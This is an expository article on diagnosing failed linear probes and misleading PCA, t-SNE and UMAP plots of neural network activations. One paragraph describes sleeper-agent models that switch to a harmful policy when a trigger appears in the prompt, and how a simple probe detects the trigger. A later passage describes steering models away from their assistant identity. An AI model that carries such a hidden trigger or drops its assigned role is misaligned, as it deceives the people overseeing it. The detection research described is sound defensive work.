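# When a linear probe or a plot fails to separate a concept: projection, probe, data or model

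## Activations, linear probes and plots

Linear probing and activation plotting are two common methods for checking whether a neural network has learned a concept. Both start from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier on the activations and checks whether it can tell inputs that have some property (a film review that is positive, a statement that is false) from inputs that lack it. In plotting, the researcher reduces each input's activations to two numbers, plots them as a point, and looks for separate groups of points. When neither method separates the groups, the cause may be the reduction to two numbers, the probe, the data or the network itself.

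### Activations as points

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic on it and hands a new list to the next layer. An activation is the list that one layer produces for one input. In a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers often work with a list known as the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a channel that all the layers share. It starts as a numerical code for the input, and each layer adds its own output to what is already there:

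activation at layer ℓ = input code + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

A transformer keeps one such list for every token (a word or a piece of one). To get a single activation for a sentence, a researcher therefore has to choose a layer and either pick one token or average over several.

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 4,096 fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Distance, direction and flatness keep their meaning in such a space, even though nobody can picture it. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, through a network and records the activation at layer 15 for each one. The activations form a cloud of 1,000 points, each labelled positive or negative. Whether the network distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones then depends partly on geometry, on how the two groups of points lie relative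 to each other.

The simplest arrangement is one in which a flat boundary runs between them. Two classes are linearly separable if there is a list of weights w and a single number b such that

w·x + b > 0 for every point x of one class,

w·x + b < 0 for every point x of the other.

The product w·x multiplies each coordinate of x by its weight and adds the results. The points where this sum is zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more.

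For example, the diagonal line through (1, 1) and (2, 2) separates crosses at (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4) from circles at (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). With w = (−1, 1) and b = 0, the formula subtracts the horizontal coordinate from the vertical one, which gives +1 for every cross and −1 for every circle. If the crosses are instead at two opposite corners of a square and the circles are at the other two, no straight line can separate them, although a curve can.

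The strict definition requires perfect separation, so a single mislabelled review can be enough to violate it. Researchers mostly want to know how close the classes come to being separable. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) allow for some error by counting a concept as linearly represented if some choice of weights and threshold keeps the average error at or below a stated limit. They also insist that such a claim has a clear meaning only for a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and distribution of inputs. The answer may differ if any of these changes.

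### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier trained to find such a boundary. For a yes-or-no concept, it computes w·x + b and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of "yes". Training starts from arbitrary values of w and b and adjusts them step by step to reduce a penalty that is large when the probe gives the wrong answer a high probability. The network's own weights stay fixed. Every local minimum of the standard penalty is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck at a worse solution.

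The researcher trains the probe on one part of the data, say 800 of the reviews, and scores it on the 200 it has not seen. With 800 points in 4,096 dimensions, some hyperplane will almost always split the training points perfectly, even if the labels came from coin flips, so a perfect score on those 800 reviews means very little. The researcher therefore reports the score on the other 200, either as accuracy or as AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. When the classes are of equal size, 0.5 on either measure is no better than guessing.

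Some probes need hardly any training. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches them to a harmful policy. MacDiarmid's team took short exchanges in which the model answered yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation and used the difference as w. This direction identified the triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, even though the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

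### What Alain and Bengio used probes for

The term "probe" owes much to Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compared their linear classifiers to thermometers placed at many points inside a network. Each layer computes only from the previous layer's output, so information about the input can never increase from one layer to the next. Yet the last layer of an image classifier can identify the object in a picture with a linear formula, an approach that is hopeless on the raw pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and a dump of the file's raw code. The code holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person deciding whether to run can use only the picture.

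Alain and Bengio tracked how linearly separable the classes become by putting a probe after each block of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block, 57% after the twelfth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. They were surprised that it fell at nearly every step, because training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any earlier separability is a by-product.

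Two smaller experiments in the same paper are relevant to failed probes. The first probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good score can therefore come partly from the architecture, so careful studies train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and compare. The second experiment used an excessively deep network of 128 layers, with a shortcut that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed no useful signal passing through the bypassed half. The poor probe scores there reflected a real fault in the model.

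The steady rise in probe accuracy with depth has not carried over to language models. Lee and colleagues report that probes for sentiment, political perspective and similar concepts tend to do best in the middle layers, and they regard the reason as an open problem. In one study of a 28-layer model, covering hallucination, refusal, truthfulness and several other behaviours, the best layer was the fifteenth. The choice of labels may be part of the reason. Alain and Bengio probed for the categories that their networks had to output, whereas the last layer of a language model has to predict the next token, which does not directly require the sentiment of a review to stay separable.

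### Plots

A projection is a map from the full activation space to a few dimensions, usually two, so that the points fit on a page. Barez and colleagues trace the practice back to Elman, who in 1991 used principal component analysis (PCA, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most) to follow the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. A projection always loses information, and this can make separate groups overlap. In the drawing of crosses and circles, if we keep only the horizontal coordinate, the crosses land on 1, 2 and 3 and the circles on 2, 3 and 4. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep every point of one class on one side of a flat boundary and count the fewest points of the other class that must fall on that side too. They prove that rotating, stretching or shifting the space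 does not change this count, as long as the map never sends two different points to the same place. A linear map from thousands of dimensions to two cannot meet this condition, so the result does not cover two-dimensional plots. A linear probe is also a projection, since it reduces each activation to the single number w·x, but unlike PCA it uses the labels to choose its direction.

### Present, readable, used

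Saying that a network "represents" a concept can mean at least three things. The information may be present in the activations, so that some procedure, however complex, could recover it. It may be linearly readable, so that a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to recover it. Or the network may use it, so that its output would change if the information changed. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find much the same distinctions in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. In one of their examples, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but no linear formula can extract it, so the brain has to process them further. People do recognise objects, so this information is both present and used, even though a linear probe at that stage would miss it.

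*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formally distinguishes between a concept's presence, readability and use. A concept is present if the activations share some mutual information with it, a statistical measure that does not depend on any readout method. Readability depends on the family of classifiers and the accepted level of error, so a nonlinear classifier may be able to read a concept that a linear one cannot. Use concerns what happens to the output when someone sets the concept to a different value. The paper proves that a concept can be present without being readable, and readable without being used.

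A layer may be big enough to store a set of concepts as directions but too small for linear probes to read them all accurately. Suppose that each concept has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that apply to the input. A layer can store far more concepts than it has dimensions, but then the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a probe for one concept picks up some interference from the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives how large the layer must be when there are m possible concepts and at most k apply at once. A suitable non-linear method can recover them all from a layer whose size grows in proportion to k·log(m/k). Linear probes need a layer whose size grows at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k), which is nearly with the square of k.

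The opposite gap, where a probe can read information that the network does not use, also occurs in real networks. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machinery, includes a test of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. A linear probe on its activations detected whether a machine had a fault with an accuracy of 0.83. When asked directly about the same cases, the model tended to report a fault and was far less accurate. Its wrong answers show only that the information does not reliably reach the answer, and some part of the network may still use it. Ravichander and colleagues gave a stronger example in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), where probes beat chance even for a property that was random noise with respect to the network's task. To determine whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers need to intervene by changing the activation and observing the output.

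Strictly speaking, a failed linear probe is evidence only about whether the concept is linearly readable. According to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers commonly take low performance as a sign that the property is absent. Barez and colleagues list that conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing.

### Why anyone expects a line

Part of the temptation comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that the phrase covers both a weak claim, that "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, and a strong claim, that all or the vast majority are.

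If the strong form is true, every concept in the network is a direction, so a competent search that finds no direction shows that the concept is missing. The weak form doesn't support that conclusion, because the concept might be one of the exceptions. The evidence favours the weak form. Probes succeed for many concepts in many models, and pushing activations along a single direction often changes behaviour in the expected way, but researchers have also found exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Smith originally called the strong form speculative, and later commented on the original post that a better title would have said it "is wrong". Even if the strong form were true, it would apply only to the features that the network actually uses, and a researcher's label may not match any of them.

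### Four explanations

When a probe scores near chance, or a plot shows the two classes as one overlapping cloud, the cause may be the projection, the probe, the data, the model, or more than one of these. The first three are faults of measurement. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that every conclusion about a network's inner workings depends partly on how the researcher measured them.

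- The projection is at fault. The classes lie apart in the full space, but the two plotted dimensions leave out the direction that separates them. This can affect probes as well, if the researcher reduces the activations before training; for one large network, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen numbers per layer out of as many as 426,320.
- The probe is at fault. A good boundary exists, but the training did not find it, perhaps because there were too few examples or because the settings held the weights back.
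- The data are at fault. The labels may be wrong, or lump together things that the network keeps apart, or the examples may differ in so many other respects that the concept drowns among them.
- The model is the reason. At that layer the network does not encode the concept at all, or it encodes it in a shape that no flat boundary can divide.

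## Why a principal component plot can hide a separable concept

A plot of activations usually shows the first two principal components. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the labels. If topic, length or formatting makes the activations vary more than the concept does, the plot shows those differences instead. The two classes can then overlap in the plot even though a flat boundary separates them in the full activation space.

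### Variance and separation

PCA first subtracts the average activation from every point, which centres the cloud on zero. Now take any direction w of length 1. Projecting the activations onto w gives one number per example, and the variance of those numbers is

variance along w = wᵀSw

Here S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The first principal component is the w that makes this variance as large as possible. The second is the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of S, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue, λ. A plot of the first two components therefore keeps a share of the total variance equal to

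(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

The labels appear nowhere in these formulas. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1930s, does use them. Let d be the difference between the means of the two classes, and let W be the covariance within the classes. LDA finds the w that maximises

(w·d)² / wᵀWw

Fisher's linear discriminant finds the direction that maximizes the ratio of the squared gap between the class means to the variance within each class. That direction is proportional to W⁻¹d, where W is the within-class covariance matrix and d is the difference between the class means. Adding a threshold turns it into a linear probe. The ratio can be large even when the gap is small, as long as the spread in that direction is even smaller.

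The two objectives are closely related. When the classes are of equal size, the total variance splits into two parts:

wᵀSw = wᵀWw + (w·d)²/4

PCA maximises the spread plus a quarter of the squared gap, whereas LDA maximises the gap divided by the spread. Greater spread within the classes therefore makes PCA more likely to pick a direction and LDA less likely to. The two methods pick the same direction only when the class means differ along one of the principal axes of W and the total variance is largest in that direction. Two round clouds of equal size meet this condition because their spread is the same in every direction, so only the gap between them varies with direction.

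Statisticians commonly kept the principal components with the largest eigenvalues before sorting data into groups. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved for a mixture of two normal distributions that these components do not necessarily contain more of the distance between the groups than the discarded ones.

### What a plot can and cannot prove

If a linear projection separates two classes, the full space separates them too. To see why, write the projection as a matrix P that turns an activation x into a point Px on the page. Suppose a straight line separates the classes there, so that a·(Px) + c is positive for every point of one class and negative for every point of the other. Since

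a·(Px) = (Pᵀa)·x

the weights w = Pᵀa and the threshold b = c produce exactly the same numbers in the full space. The separating hyperplane consists of all the points that land on the line.

Overlap in a plot does not show that two classes overlap in the full space. The crosses and circles were separable, but they overlapped when only their horizontal coordinate was kept.

Separation in a plot is much more informative than a failure to separate, partly because it rarely happens by chance. Unlike a hyperplane in thousands of dimensions, a straight line in a two-dimensional plot can't fit arbitrary labels. It can separate 20 points in only 382 of the roughly one million ways to label them with two classes. PCA also doesn't use the labels, so it can't fit its directions to them. If a line cleanly separates hundreds of examples by label, the two classes really do differ in some way, although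 the difference may not be the concept the researcher had in mind.

Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) describe the geometry using convex hulls. The convex hull of a class is the smallest shape without dents that contains all its points. A hyperplane strictly separates two classes exactly when their hulls do not touch. Projecting along a direction makes the hulls meet if a line in that direction passes through both, just as two balloons that hang well apart cast overlapping shadows if one ray of light passes through both.

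A theorem from work on removing a property such as gender from word representations, without disturbing the other properties, shows that dropping one well-chosen dimension is enough to end the strict separability of one property while keeping all the others separable. This holds when the points have no special alignment, there are no more properties than dimensions, and every combination of properties occurs in the data. PCA does not search for such a projection, so we can't use the theorem to predict how often a plot will lose a concept. But a plot that separates reviews by length and by genre may still fail to separate them by sentiment, even when the full representations do.

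### An example in 100 dimensions

Suppose each activation has 100 coordinates and half the examples belong to each class. The first coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Its variance is 1² + 0.25² = 1.0625. The other 99 coordinates are independent of the class. Two of them vary a lot, perhaps because of topic and length, and the remaining 97 hardly vary.

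| Coordinates | Variance of each | Share of total variance | Gap between class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the concept) | 1.0625 | 2.1% | 2 |
| 2 (nuisance) | 25 | 48.3% | 0 |
| 3 (nuisance) | 16 | 30.9% | 0 |
| 4 to 100 | 0.1 | 18.7% together | 0 |

The first two principal components are coordinates 2 and 3. Plotting them keeps 79% of the variance, but both classes have the same distribution in the plot, so not even a curved boundary could tell them apart better than guessing.

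A probe with a weight of 1 on the first coordinate, zero on all the others and a threshold of zero is over 99.99% accurate. It makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000.

The concept would appear in the plot only if the variance of the first coordinate exceeded 16. The class means would then have to be about 8 apart instead of 2, even though the classes barely overlap at 2. In this example, a researcher could find the two groups by plotting the third component, but that would not always work. If the last 97 coordinates had a variance of 2 each, the concept would be in the last of the 100 components, and the same probe would be exactly as accurate as before.

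The argument still holds for real activations, where concepts don't each have their own coordinate. Rotating the whole cloud mixes the coordinates, and the principal components and the probe's direction rotate with it.

### A feature that the network computes but the plot leaves out

Ordinary training can produce the same situation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small four-layer network to predict two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones, using a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which a linear classifier cannot compute from those inputs. After training, the network predicted both features perfectly on new lists.

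Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then examined the activations in the last layer before the outputs. They used linear regression to predict the activations from the value of each feature. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the hard one only around 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the points form two clear clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible influence.

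The network has learned the hard feature, although someone who saw only this plot might conclude otherwise. It computes each output from a weighted sum of these same activations, so its last step is in effect a linear probe for the hard feature, and that probe is perfectly accurate.

Two further tests confirm that the plot leaves out something the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one, and stayed there until they kept at least four. They also computed the difference between the activation patterns for a feature's presence and absence, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test example without affecting its answer about the other, except when the change to the activations was extremely large.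 Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the answer about the easy one.

Part of the gap in variance comes from the order in which the network learned the features. Even before the network was trained, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from this layer with at least 98% accuracy, and the network learned that feature almost at once. The easy feature's variance then kept growing, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

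The rest of the gap is related to the number of ways a network can compute a non-linear feature. For example, to compute "exactly one of X and Y is true", a network could check whether at least one is true and then exclude the case where both are. It could also check for X without Y and for Y without X, then combine the results. Each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations, so the variance is spread over several directions instead of concentrated along the one that gives the final answer. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all possible patterns of the relevant inputs explained together. A large gap between the features remained if the network had learned both at the same time, but it disappeared if the network had learned the hard one first.

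Frequency matters as well as difficulty. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. Harder features were also sometimes represented more strongly than easier ones. In one experiment, ResNets, a common type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In another, a particular combination of training settings gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end of training. So a researcher can't correct for the bias by assuming that the weakly represented features are always the difficult ones.

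These networks are tiny compared with language models, but there is some evidence of the same mismatch in larger networks. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the top principal component at layer 12 of LLaMA-7B-Chat mainly stripped away the response's format, so the model answered directly, and the core content changed little. The horizontal axis of a principal component plot of that layer would therefore show formatting.

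Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top eight dimensions, with about 95% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. With 256 dimensions and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. Salfati applied the projection across several blocks, so errors could build up, and did not identify which concepts were lost. Still, the last 0.1% of the variance clearly contained information the model needed.

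### Discarded components and unfamiliar inputs

Running the model on the top components alone, and checking whether its answers change, tests whether the discarded components matter only for the inputs tried. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that the answers can stay the same on familiar inputs but change on new ones.

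Friedman's team studied attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens each token draws on. The transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. A token draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys best match its query. The team trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and computed their top singular vectors, which are closely related to principal components. They then replaced every key and query in the second layer with its projection onto the top few of these vectors.

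Some test strings used new brackets but followed a pattern of opening and closing that had occurred in training. On these, the simplified model with four dimensions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

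The top components seem to have captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This was enough for the familiar strings, but the new ones required finer distinctions.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that seemed to copy such names reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. But more deeply nested Java code produced no noticeable gap, perhaps because human-written code contains many other clues about which bracket comes next.

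There are two plausible explanations, with different remedies. The sample used to compute the components may have lacked the inputs on which the missing directions matter, in which case a broader sample would help. Or the directions may have been present but had too little variance to be kept, like the hard feature in the earlier experiment, in which case more data of the same kind would not help. The experiments used small models and simplified only one part at a time, so they don't show how large the effect is in a modern chatbot. They do show that agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the lower components can be ignored.

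### How preprocessing changes the plot

Researchers usually process activations before plotting them, and how they do this can determine what the plot shows. PCA works with squared distances, so very long activations strongly influence the result. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) illustrates that in GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token's activation is far longer than the others throughout the middle layers. In LLaMA this happens with almost any token in first position, not just the special marker that normally opens a text.

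If 999 activations have length 1 and one has length 100, the long one has a squared length of 10,000, while the squared lengths of the others add up to 999. The first component then points almost directly along the long activation, and the other 999 are crowded into a small area of the plot. Ning and colleagues often leave out the first token for this reason.

Activations also grow longer from layer to layer, so the later layers dominate any plot that combines several. Ning's team therefore scaled every activation to length 1 before running PCA. The resulting plots show an orderly progression through the layers, which the differences in length would otherwise have hidden. But scaling also erases any concept that the network encodes in the length of an activation.

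Another choice is whether to subtract the average first. Ning and colleagues skip this step to keep the origin in place. Without it, PCA maximises the average squared distance from zero along a direction instead of the variance. If all the data lie far from zero, the first component points mostly towards their average and reveals little about how the data points differ from each other.

Preprocessing can also break the guarantee that groups that are separated in the plot are separable in the full space. The proof requires every plotted point to be a linear projection of one example. Scaling to length 1 is not linear, so a line that separates the scaled points may not correspond to a flat boundary between the originals, unless that boundary passes through the origin. Averaging causes a different problem for a concept such as sentiment, because the averages of two groups can lie far apart while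 the individual examples overlap heavily. Ning's team averaged over texts or token positions to reduce clutter, which suits their purpose of comparing layers and positions.

Looking beyond the first two components often helps. Ning and colleagues computed six and plotted all 15 pairs. In GPT-2, a token's position in the text traced a clear pattern in every pair, but in LLaMA the pattern faded in the later pairs. Plotting every pair soon becomes impractical, since 100 components would require 4,950 plots.

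### What PCA is good for

None of these cases shows a fault in PCA. No other linear projection to two dimensions keeps more of the variance in the centred activations or reconstructs them with a smaller squared error. The mistake is to read this guarantee about variance as one about concepts. Barez and colleagues list optimal reconstruction among PCA's strengths, but they note that using PCA to find meaningful features requires assuming that variance lines up with those features. In the benchmarks they review, PCA did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and at steering models. It did better in some tests of locating information inside a model, where it could beat sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features.

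PCA also needs no labels, so it can reveal a distinction that nobody thought to look for. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles similar to the model's usual helpful assistant at the other.

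Lu and colleagues tested this hypothesis. They first computed a new direction by subtracting the average activation over the characters from the average activation of the default assistant. This direction was similar to the first component but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). They then pushed the models' activations along the new direction, and pushing away from the assistant made the models more willing to adopt another identity completely. They recommend the difference of means to anyone repeating the work, because the first component may not match the assistant direction in every model.

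PCA succeeded here largely because of the experiment's design. Every character answered the same questions, and averaging over many responses cancelled most of the variation between answers, leaving mainly the differences between characters. In ordinary conversations, the components that Lu and colleagues found accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance, and the first component from PCA on those raw activations could easily have captured something else. PCA is most likely to find a concept when the researcher has arranged the data so that little else varies.

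Ignoring variance altogether would be no better, because many components are noise. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) note that all but two dimensions of the activations in their two-feature network are irrelevant to its output. They consider variance-based analyses useful because strongly represented features do affect behaviour, but they worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much.

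When labels are available, a researcher can check whether the projection is the problem by training a linear probe on the full activations and plotting held-out examples by their probe score. If the examples separate, the original plot hid the concept. If they don't, the projection cannot be the whole explanation, and the next things to check are the probe, the data and the model.

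## What t-SNE and UMAP plots can and cannot show

When a PCA plot shows one overlapping cloud, researchers often try t-SNE or UMAP next. Both methods place points so that near neighbours stay near, and they often reveal groups that PCA hides. If a straight line separates two classes in a linear projection such as PCA, a hyperplane separates them in the full space. This doesn't hold for t-SNE or UMAP, where two classes can appear apart even though no hyperplane separates them. Classes that a hyperplane does separate can also overlap in the plot.

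### How t-SNE works

t-SNE turns distances into probabilities, both in the full space and on the page, and then moves the points on the page until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, define the probability that point i has point j as its neighbour as

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

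Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the two activations, and σᵢ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The sum runs over every point except i, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a point has only three possible neighbours, at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and 2σᵢ² equals 1. Their probabilities are then 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%, so the two farther points get very little of the total.

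The researcher sets σᵢ indirectly by choosing the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have and is typically between 5 and 50. Perplexity equals 2^H, where H is the entropy of the point's probabilities in bits. A probability spread evenly over 30 points has a perplexity of 30, while the three probabilities above have a perplexity of 1.2. The program searches for the σᵢ that gives each point the chosen perplexity, so σᵢ is small where the points are dense and large where they are sparse. This evens out differences in density. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the clusters came out about the same size.

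t-SNE then combines the two directions into one value per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. For the positions y on the page, it uses a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

t-SNE gives each pair of points a similarity value, which falls much more slowly with distance on the page than in the full space. This makes up for the lack of room on a page, where at most three points can all be equally far from each other, compared with 11 in ten dimensions. The slower fall lets points that are moderately far apart in the full space lie much further apart on the page, which opens up gaps between groups.

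Finally, t-SNE minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Close neighbours have a large pᵢⱼ, so placing them far apart adds a lot to this sum, while placing two distant points side by side adds little. The program usually starts from random positions and moves the points step by step to reduce the sum. The result can depend on the starting positions, so two runs on the same data may produce different plots.

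### How UMAP differs

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018), also starts from neighbours. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) gives the strength of each link as

v(j|i) = exp(−(distance from i to j − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a link of full strength, however far away it is. UMAP then treats the two values for a pair as the probabilities of two independent links, and computes the probability that at least one exists.

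In t-SNE, the probabilities of all pairs add up to 1, but UMAP models each pair separately, as either linked or not. UMAP's cost function has one term that pulls linked points together and another that pushes unlinked points apart. To save time, the program applies the push only to a random sample of pairs. Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, note that such shortcuts change what UMAP minimises, and that researchers took several years to work out what it does minimise.

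### Why separation and overlap do not carry over

Unlike PCA, t-SNE and UMAP have no fixed formula that turns an activation into a position on the plot. A point's position depends on its neighbours, their neighbours and the starting positions, so a line across the plot need not correspond to any flat boundary in the activation space.

Two linked rings are a simple example of false separation. No plane can separate them, because each ring passes through the other. But when Wattenberg and colleagues plotted linked rings using t-SNE with a low perplexity, the plot showed two separate loops.

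An example of false overlap is the earlier case with 100 coordinates, in the version where the last 97 have a variance of 2 each and a linear probe is still almost perfect. The squared distance between two activations averages about 470 within a class and 474 between classes, with a standard deviation of about 100 across pairs. Each point's nearest neighbours therefore come from the two classes in nearly equal numbers. Since t-SNE and UMAP work from these neighbours, changing the perplexity is unlikely to help.

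### Clusters that look stronger than they are

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *T-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that nobody can infer from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data is clustered. They measured strength with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters with hardly any gap between them. For any clustered dataset, there is another with a score arbitrarily close to 0 and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots.

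The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Suppose two points lie at distances of 1 and 2 from a third. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.20. The second point was twice as far away as the first and is now only 1.5% farther, but t-SNE treats both cases identically. Bergam and colleagues used this to build an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's clusters were much weaker, but its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

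This theorem is about distances. Adding C to every squared distance may not affect a linear probe, because it is equivalent to giving each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that point and zero for all the others. Any hyperplane that separated the classes before still does so if it gives the new coordinates zero weight. In that case the plot exaggerates how compact the classes are, but a researcher who concludes that a probe could separate them is right. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such a constant may even help filter out noise.

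They also proved that nearly identical datasets can have completely different plots. In one demonstration, they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1%, and t-SNE produced very different plots depending on the changes. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so this could matter in practice.

Adding a single point can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam's team generated 400 points in two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. When they added one point at the centre of the data, the groups vanished from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. Adding 220 such points to a language model's activations for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics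 roughly halved the plot's silhouette score. These were deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often the problem arises by accident. UMAP also drew similar plots for the blood cells and their impostor, but adding a single point affected it less than t-SNE.

### Clusters that go missing

t-SNE can also miss clusters without any tampering. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), who in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* collected five real or simulated datasets, ranging from 58,000 space shuttle records to 11 million particle collisions. In each one, strong links between neighbours were much denser within clusters than between them. Yet three of the t-SNE plots looked like a diamond full of small fragments, one like a ball and one like a tangle of hair.

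Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 on the three smallest datasets, but the clusters didn't appear. Better optimisation methods often further reduced the divergence that t-SNE minimises, but they still didn't reveal the clusters. Another method showed them clearly, even though its plots had a higher divergence than t-SNE's. The problem is therefore t-SNE's objective, and running the program for longer won't fix it.

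This is compatible with *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018), which proves that t-SNE shows clusters under certain conditions. The proof requires roughly round clusters with wide gaps between them. Yang's team checked seven datasets, including three of their own five, and none met these conditions.

### Draganov and Dohn's tests

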